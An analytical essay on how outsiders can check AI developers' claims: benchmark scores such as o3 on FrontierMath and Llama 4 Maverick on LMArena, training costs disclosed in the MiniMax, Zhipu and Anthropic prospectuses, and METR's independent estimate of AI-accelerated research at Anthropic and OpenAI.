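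According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it conceded that it should have been more open with them.

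OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems. It had promised not to train on them, but only in a "verbal agreement", as Epoch AI acknowledged in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In January 2025 Epoch AI was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own the problems and see the questions. A developer with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

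The o3 results are some evidence that OpenAI didn't cheat by training on the solutions. OpenAI had most of them, and a model trained directly on them would probably have scored far higher than 25%, yet the released o3 scored only 10%.

The terms have since become somewhat stricter. By the time Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 2026, it was withholding the solutions to 53 of the 290 main problems. It had also added 48 harder ones, called Tier 4, and OpenAI had neither the questions nor the solutions for 20 of these. If OpenAI trained on the solutions it held, its models should do better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* give the comparison for two models:

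| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, main set | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. The main set is less reassuring because only 53 solutions were withheld. A difference of up to about 15 percentage points could easily be chance, so OpenAI could have gained a modest advantage from its access without anyone being able to tell.

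Re-tests also can't expose faulty questions if every tester uses the same questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

### Meta's two Mavericks

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

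When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the LMArena leaderboard listed "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it was not the model people could download, though many assumed it was. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the model's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

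LMArena then added the downloadable version. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below several older rivals, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the Maverick version on LMArena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the leaderboard, had published a rule that it would list only models the public could download or use through an online service. LMArena listed the experimental Maverick even though it seems to have broken that rule. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that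 the model was customised, and promised to change its own policies.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. He said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests to raise its scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This suggests that the problem went beyond one leaderboard. His statement calls for some caution because he was leaving to start a company and was openly critical of Meta's AI leadership, but it also embarrassed a company where he had worked for more than a decade.

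### The best of 27

Meta had also privately tested many other models on the leaderboard. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected contests from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 anonymous models from Meta, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. Developers could see how each model did and publish only the score of the one they chose to release.

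Choosing the highest score would help a developer even if all its entries were equally good. Each measured score differs from the true one by a random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. These errors average zero, but the largest of them doesn't. A standard approximation places the largest of n errors at the point below which a share

(n − 0.375) ÷ (n + 0.25)

of all errors fall. For n = 27 this is 97.7%, and in a normal distribution 97.7% of values lie below 2 standard deviations above the average. So the best of 27 equal entries should score about 2 standard deviations above its true level.

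To turn this into points, we need the standard deviation, which is about 347 ÷ √votes for a model evenly matched with its opponents if there are no ties. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equal entries tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard deviations | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
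| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI developer Cohere, tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

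LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the result was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can benefit from the noise by picking the higher score. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. An 11-point lead corresponds to fewer than 2 extra votes in every 100.

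LMArena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulations, which had suggested much larger gains. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. As LMArena pointed out, these gains depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers chose themselves.

The effect of luck on a score also shrinks as new votes come in. If a model enters the leaderboard with a 22-point bonus from 1,000 lucky votes and collects another 3,000 votes after release, the bonus falls to about 5 or 6 points. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

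New votes don't remove the gain from real differences between versions. If the true scores of the 27 models had a standard deviation of, say, 30 points, the best would be about 60 points above their average however many people voted. LMArena sees testing several versions as useful because it helps developers find their best model. That is true if voters' tastes match what customers need and the developer releases the model it picked. Meta published the score of one version and released another, so correcting the score for luck would have done little to prevent the confusion.

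Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the 27 models scored, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained. LMArena and its critics also dispute how fair the system was. LMArena said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. LMArena had first replied that it published only the released model's score. Willison complained that this didn't address how developers had picked that model.

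### What exposure cost

Outsiders found the problem with Maverick much sooner than the problem with o3, mainly because Meta released its model at once.

| | o3 on FrontierMath | Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| From announcement to re-test | About four months | Days |
| Cost of re-test | Over $50,000 for ARC Prize's incomplete run at the highest setting | Little, since visitors vote for free |
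| Penalty | Critical press coverage | Lower ranking, critical press coverage and a shake-up inside Meta |

OpenAI announced the score four months before the release, so it could benefit from the score while nobody could check it. When the lower result appeared, customers could already test o3 on their own work. OpenAI kept working with Epoch AI, and there is no sign that it lost much business over the difference between the two scores.

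Meta's AI team suffered more, mostly from the reaction of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*. It's hard to say how much of this was punishment for the misleading scores, because Llama 4 was also widely seen as a flop. Zuckerberg might have been nearly as annoyed by a weak model with honest scores.

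These cases only partly fit the reputation model. Quick checks exposed the misleading scores, but the developers had published them anyway, which makes sense if they expected exposure to do them little harm. Both also had a defence, since Chen had mentioned the heavy computing and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Outside testers can discourage false scores more easily than true scores that readers are likely to misunderstand.

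### Who re-runs new models in 2026

Independent tests now often appear on or soon after the day of release. Epoch AI had access to GPT-5.4 before its launch. Artificial Analysis calculates its own intelligence index for new models and measures the performance of current ones every six hours. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* lists performance separately from intelligence, so the frequent tests are presumably of speed.

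Arena has closed the loophole that Meta used. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test or withhold the score.

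Developers can still test several anonymous versions of a model in private and withdraw any of them, as long as Arena has the capacity. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and allowing each developer perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation. It marks scores as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which corrects for luck but not for tuning to voters' tastes.

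Arena also sells its services to the companies it ranks. Its paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations, the company said in *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. Arena would lose its value to these customers if the public stopped trusting the rankings, so it has a strong reason not to sell places in them. It may have less reason to set stricter limits on private testing, because its paying customers might not want them.

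Epoch AI faces similar pressures. Elon Musk's company xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied the computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish its findings, and reported that Grok 4 solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems. This and the o3 result show that a tester can accept a developer's funding and still publish unfavorable results.

Early access gives developers a less visible influence over testers. A tester that wants results by launch day needs the developer's permission, and may worry about losing access after a harsh report. Developers can also favour testers whose benchmarks suit their models. A tester can avoid these problems by waiting for the release and paying the normal price, but its results then arrive after the initial publicity. Even then, it may need help paying for the tests. ARC Prize thanked OpenAI for credits that paid for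 some of its tests of the released o3.

A tester with early access may also see a version that the developer later changes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

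Another difficulty is that a benchmark can no longer separate the best models once their scores approach its maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which means missing a single problem. Epoch AI has started a new benchmark, described in its *FrontierMath*, made of problems that nobody has solved. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them. The new benchmark has a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and no sponsor can hold the answers in advance because no answers are known yet.

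### Scores that outsiders can't re-run

The 25% score for o3 remains unconfirmed because OpenAI never released that version. The same problem affects claims about models that developers have withdrawn or use only internally. An outside tester with early access can confirm a score at the time, as ARC Prize did, but others can't repeat the test later.

Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also means most outsiders can't check the score. Epoch AI can't share OpenAI's FrontierMath problems without written permission, so other groups have to rely on one of the two organisations. The questions also don't stay entirely private during a test, because the tester has to send them to wherever the model runs. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. It couldn't do that with GPT-5.2 Pro because OpenAI hasn't released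 the model's weights. Epoch AI's usual software kept timing out with that model, so it typed the problems into the ChatGPT website.

An outsider who runs the released model on the same questions may still be unable to match the developer's score without knowing how much computing the developer allowed per question. A lower result then has several innocent explanations, and the developer doesn't have to say which is right. For outsiders to check the score, the developer would need to publish the number of attempts, the token limit, the software around the model and the rule for choosing the final answer, and sell customers access to the same settings.

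## Training costs in the share prospectuses of MiniMax, Zhipu and Anthropic

A developer can refuse to explain how it got a benchmark score, but if it sells shares to the public, it has to publish what it spends, and investors can sue if the figures are wrong. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic filed in October to list on Nasdaq. Each had to issue a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors.

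### Who pays when a prospectus is wrong

In the United States, the prospectus is part of a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if the statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect. They can also recover if it omitted a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences other than showing that something else caused the losses. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, and its auditors are liable only for the accounts they certified.

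Investors misled by a press release have a harder case. Under the general American rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement and that they relied on it when they traded. Customers and rivals who believed the same figure can't use either rule, because they didn't trade shares.

MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so it registered its prospectus under section 342C of Hong Kong's Companies (Winding Up and Miscellaneous Provisions) Ordinance, which covers companies incorporated outside Hong Kong. Under that law, directors and others who authorised a prospectus must compensate investors who relied on it and lost money because of an untrue statement. They can also go to prison for up to three years unless they had good reason to believe the statement was true. A material omission counts as an untrue statement. Hong Kong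 doesn't have American-style class actions, so small investors depend more on the regulator. In 2012 the regulator got a court to order Hontex, a fabric maker that had overstated its sales in its prospectus, to buy back shares for about HK$1 billion.

Having to return the money isn't enough to deter a lie, because the company keeps the money if the lie goes undetected. The rest of the deterrent has to come from prison, directors' personal liability and the fall in value of the founders' shares.

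Regulators don't vouch for the numbers in these prospectuses. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

### What an auditor checks

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatements, including fraudulent ones. To check a cloud-computing bill, auditors can compare the company's books with invoices, contracts and bank payments, and ask the supplier to confirm the amount. Because some of this evidence comes from outside the developer, it is much better than a consistency check on the developer's published numbers.

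However, auditors work from samples and ignore errors too small to matter to investors. By a common rule of thumb, the threshold is around 1% of a total such as revenue or costs. MiniMax is a client of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had operating costs of about $283 million in the first nine months of 2025. One per cent of that is $2.8 million, about five times what MiniMax said it had spent on reinforcement learning for its M1 model.

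Auditors also don't test benchmark scores, judge whether a training run was efficient or count the GPU-hours that went into each model. They normally read the rest of the prospectus only to see whether it contradicts the accounts.

Some of the financial figures are unaudited too. MiniMax's prospectus had audited accounts for the nine months to September 2025, but the 2024 figures beside them were unaudited. The half-year results in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* were also unaudited. American rules also allow unaudited half-year figures in a registration statement. The company is still liable for them, but the auditor generally isn't.

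### MiniMax's $534,700 and its $142 million

In June 2025 MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model with open weights. Its technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), gives a rental cost of "just $534,700" for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips. If three weeks means 21 days, that is 258,000 GPU-hours at about $2.07 each, close to the $2 DeepSeek had assumed. The figure is therefore consistent with the hardware. In its announcement, MiniMax called the cost "an order of magnitude less than initially anticipated".

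MiniMax stated clearly that this figure covered only the reinforcement learning. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, it is the cost of a final run, but it covers an even smaller part of the work. It leaves out the base model, MiniMax-Text-01, and the worked examples MiniMax used before reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the experiments in which engineers found that DeepSeek's training algorithm worked badly on their model and designed another.

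The largest omission that outsiders can estimate is a second round of pre-training, in which MiniMax trained Text-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 45.9 billion parameters per token, so this took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, it would have cost $3.3 million, six times the published figure.

Six months later, MiniMax broke down its spending in a late draft of its prospectus:

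| Expense, January to September 2025 | Amount | Multiple of $534,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing for training | $142.4 million | 266 |
| Research staff, excluding share awards | $28.5 million | 53 |
| All research and development | $180.3 million | 337 |
| Cloud computing for serving users | $38.0 million | 71 |

The figures cover different things, so these multiples don't measure exaggeration. The $142.4 million paid for nine months of training, experiments, evaluation and prototypes at MiniMax, which makes video, speech and music models as well as language models. The $534,700 paid for three weeks' work on one model, M1. Even with the second round of pre-training added, M1 would account for less than 3% of the training bill.

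Investors can't use the audited total to check the M1 figure either, because MiniMax divided its research spending by type of expense, not by model. If M1's reinforcement learning had really cost $5 million, the $142.4 million total would already include that amount, and the accounts would look the same. A developer can therefore publish a false cost for one model alongside accurate accounts.

A company can also report accurate figures but interpret them flatteringly. MiniMax's spending on training rose by 38% in a year, and fell from 530% of revenue to 266.5% only because revenue rose by 175%. MiniMax told investors that the percentage fell because of "improved training efficiency" and the scalability of its infrastructure. It may well have become more efficient, but investors can't tell from the accounts, which don't include how much training the money bought.

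### Dividing the bill between training and serving

MiniMax counts computing used to answer users' requests as a cost of sales and computing used for training as a research expense. Investors watch gross profit, which is revenue minus cost of sales, for signs that a business could eventually make money. A developer therefore has a reason to classify as much computing as possible under training.

Small changes in how a company labels its computing costs can greatly change its reported gross margin. MiniMax's gross profit for the nine months was $12.5 million, or 23% of revenue. If it had counted $5 million of its serving costs as training costs, its gross margin would have been 33%, and its reported training costs would have risen by less than 4%. There is no evidence that MiniMax did this. But it uses one framework for both kinds of work and shifts computing between them as needed, so it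 has to decide how to divide the cost. Outside readers see only the result, not the method or the usage logs, which an auditor can ask to see.

Relabelling can't hide the total, since the loss stays the same whichever way the company divides the bill.

### Zhipu's research spending

Zhipu's research and development cost RMB 84 million in 2022 and RMB 2,195 million in 2024. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives an audited figure of RMB 3,180 million for 2025, more than four times the company's revenue that year.

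These totals include salaries and other expenses as well as computing, so they are less useful for judging training costs than MiniMax's separate line. Zhipu spent RMB 1,595 million on research and development in the first half of 2025. A final run as expensive as DeepSeek-V3's, about RMB 40 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, would have been about 2.5% of that total and a larger share of Zhipu's computing costs.

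### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic earned none of the nine compute points in the 2025 Transparency Index. A year later it was publishing its spending on computing, because it wanted to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives these figures from the registration statement:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
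|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $2.334 billion | $8.945 billion |
| Expense as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |

The $8.945 billion total doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on training. If serving customers cost 30% of revenue, $4.1 billion of the total would be left for training and everything else, compared with $1.6 billion if it cost 45%. Even an exact split wouldn't give the cost of any one Claude model, because a single experiment or dataset can contribute to several models and the company would have to decide how to divide its cost among them.

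Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train therefore can't be checked against these totals. A cost of $50 million would equal about 2% of Anthropic's computing expense in the first half of 2025, a year after that model came out. The filing is compatible with his remark, but it would also be compatible with a figure three times as high.

An earlier estimate of Anthropic's total training spending is easier to compare. The *Private Company Research Note* put it at $4.1 billion for 2025. If computing expense grew at a steady rate between the two half-years, it would have been about $4.6 billion in the second half of 2025 and $6.9 billion for the year. Training would then have made up about 60% of the year's computing expense. That is believable, but the note's author and methods are unknown, so the rough agreement is weak evidence.

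Anthropic's unaudited revenue figures turned out to be fairly accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of press reports from before the filing, gives $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a projected $10.9 billion for the second. The total is about 4% below the revenue Anthropic later reported in its filing. Anthropic had shared the first-quarter figure with investors. It had a strong reason to be accurate, since it was preparing to publish its accounts and those investors would soon be able to check the figure against them.

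Accounting rules also affect how large a training bill looks. A developer that rents chips records the rent as an expense as it uses them. One that buys chips spreads the price over several years, so $10 billion of hardware expected to last five years appears as an expense of $2 billion a year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, so its later accounts may be hard to compare with those in the prospectuses.

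Reported costs also depend on what the supplier charges. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which leaked to the press. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder. An auditor can confirm what OpenAI paid Microsoft, but a rival without such a partner might pay a different price for the same computing.

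Even an accurate headline number can give the wrong impression of what AI costs. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes. Its operating loss was $693 million.

### Forecasts and missing quarters

Anthropic's future costs are much larger and less certain than its past ones. Forlini puts its planned spending on computing at up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two presumably count different contracts or periods. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic must pay for much of this computing even if its customers leave. A company is unlikely to volunteer that information, but leaving it out could expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

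Investors usually can't sue just because a forecast proves wrong. A 1995 American law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. The law excludes initial public offerings, but courts have developed a similar principle that covers them. The warnings have to be specific, and they don't protect a company that describes something as a risk when it has already happened. Anthropic's plan to have AI speed up its own research, which Mowshowitz calls its core business plan, is mostly a forecast.

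Leaving out a recent result is harder to defend than making a poor forecast. The October filing covered the period to the end of June, and some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a disappointing third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the company had only had 26 days to prepare full accounts, and he expected the results in the next amendment. Disclosure theory describes the same problem, in which outsiders can't tell whether a firm is withholding information or doesn't have it yet. Here the law limits how long that doubt can last, because Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so a company has to fill any material gap before it sells the shares.

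The law also gives companies a reason to say less outside the prospectus. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft. The announcement relied on an SEC rule that allows only a short notice, and it included no financial figures. A developer that stops discussing its costs shortly before a share sale may simply be following its lawyers' advice.

### Penalties for exaggerated AI claims

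American authorities have punished companies for false claims about AI, though the best-known cases don't concern training costs. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they didn't. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought fraud charges against the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged the founder told investors that AI completed purchases automatically, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

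The fines in the first case were small, but the criminal charges in the second show that a founder can face prison for what a private company tells its investors. In both cases, the authorities had to establish whether the AI did the work, which is a fairly simple question. It would be harder to prove that a developer had understated the cost of a model, because they would need its chip logs and a definition of cost that the developer had clearly violated. If the developer reported only the cost of the final training run and stated what that figure excluded, the figure would be very hard to challenge.

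They would also have to show that the figure was material. The $534,700 figure for M1 is under 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on training in nine months, so an error in it would hardly affect the accounts. But a small cost may still matter to investors because of what it implies about a developer's skill, as DeepSeek's seems to have done. A false figure could therefore be material if the company used it to sell shares.

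An issuer can avoid the risk by being vague. MiniMax says in its draft prospectus that it takes a "cost-efficient approach" to AI. American courts generally treat such phrases as sales talk too vague to sue over. So liability can make a developer's precise figures more trustworthy, but it can also give the developer a reason to publish fewer of them.

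## How fast AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Auditors can check what a developer paid for computing, but they can't tell from its accounts how much AI is speeding up its research. Outsiders can't work this out from released models either, because the developer's best models may be unreleased. Anthropic and OpenAI both published evidence on the subject in 2026. The speedup matters because if each AI model helps to build a better one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI could improve faster than people can test and control it.

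Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. A developer that reports a large speedup gives investors reason to expect that it will pull ahead, and engineers reason to expect that they would work with the best tools there. But reporting a large speedup can also oblige the developer to add safeguards, and it may alarm regulators.

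Both companies have advertised their speed and warned about it at the same time. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also urged the industry to slow down that month, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and a few weeks later the company filed to sell shares. Reporting a large speed-up would have supported both the warning and the sale, but reporting a small one would have kept Anthropic below its own threshold. Readers therefore can't assume that the figure is too high, as they might with a benchmark score.

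### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave access to its staff and internal data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the results, puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

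METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers someone can grade.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of successive models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

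METR included unreleased models, which it placed on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic staff got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

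| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The result also depends on the baseline, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 12 points a year, a gain of 19 points a year is only 1.6 times as fast.

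METR's team wasn't unanimous, and its overall judgement rested partly on evidence it couldn't publish. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

Whether a developer has reached a threshold could depend on that 80%. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. The developer has reached a threshold of two if all acceleration counts, but not if only the part that AI caused counts.

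In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict a doubling of overall research speed. If AI makes people 12 times faster at half of the research process and the other half is spent waiting for training runs, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

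An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate was limited to well-specified tasks.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. According to Bot Mutiny, that material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of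 bottlenecks and forecasts.

The stated reason for the cuts is believable, because a rival would learn a lot from an exact account of which parts of Anthropic's research had sped up and what was still slowing it down. But the same cuts would also hide anything embarrassing.

In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

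The redactions would have done more damage if Anthropic had also controlled the conclusions. METR based its view on everything it saw and could publish that view freely, so the redactions limited what readers could check but did not change METR's conclusions. Readers also know that material was removed, though they still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

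A developer may be more willing to publish sensitive data once a rival has published similar data, because doing so then gives away less. In November Pachocki released a chart of OpenAI's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data.

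These curves could soon give developers the same incentive to misreport as the EU's compute threshold does. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer close to a limit would then benefit from reporting a higher loss than its model had, and outsiders couldn't test an unreleased model to check.

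### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR had seen was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

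METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the company's doubts, and readers were likely to imagine a speed-up further below two than Anthropic had calculated.

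METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a separate article that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

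On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This wording let Anthropic say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong. Expectations are also hard to prove false, which is useful in a document that investors can sue over. But the wording could also be innocent, since the evidence about current models was uncertain enough that METR's own team disagreed, and a company that expects to meet a threshold soon is right to act before it is sure.

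METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR 2026). The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but other tests of the model had appeared by then.

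Anthropic had also kept much of the February evidence private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers hadn't considered whether omitting it was appropriate. By November, METR was telling readers which of its conclusions relied on material Anthropic had removed.

### OpenAI's 46%

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

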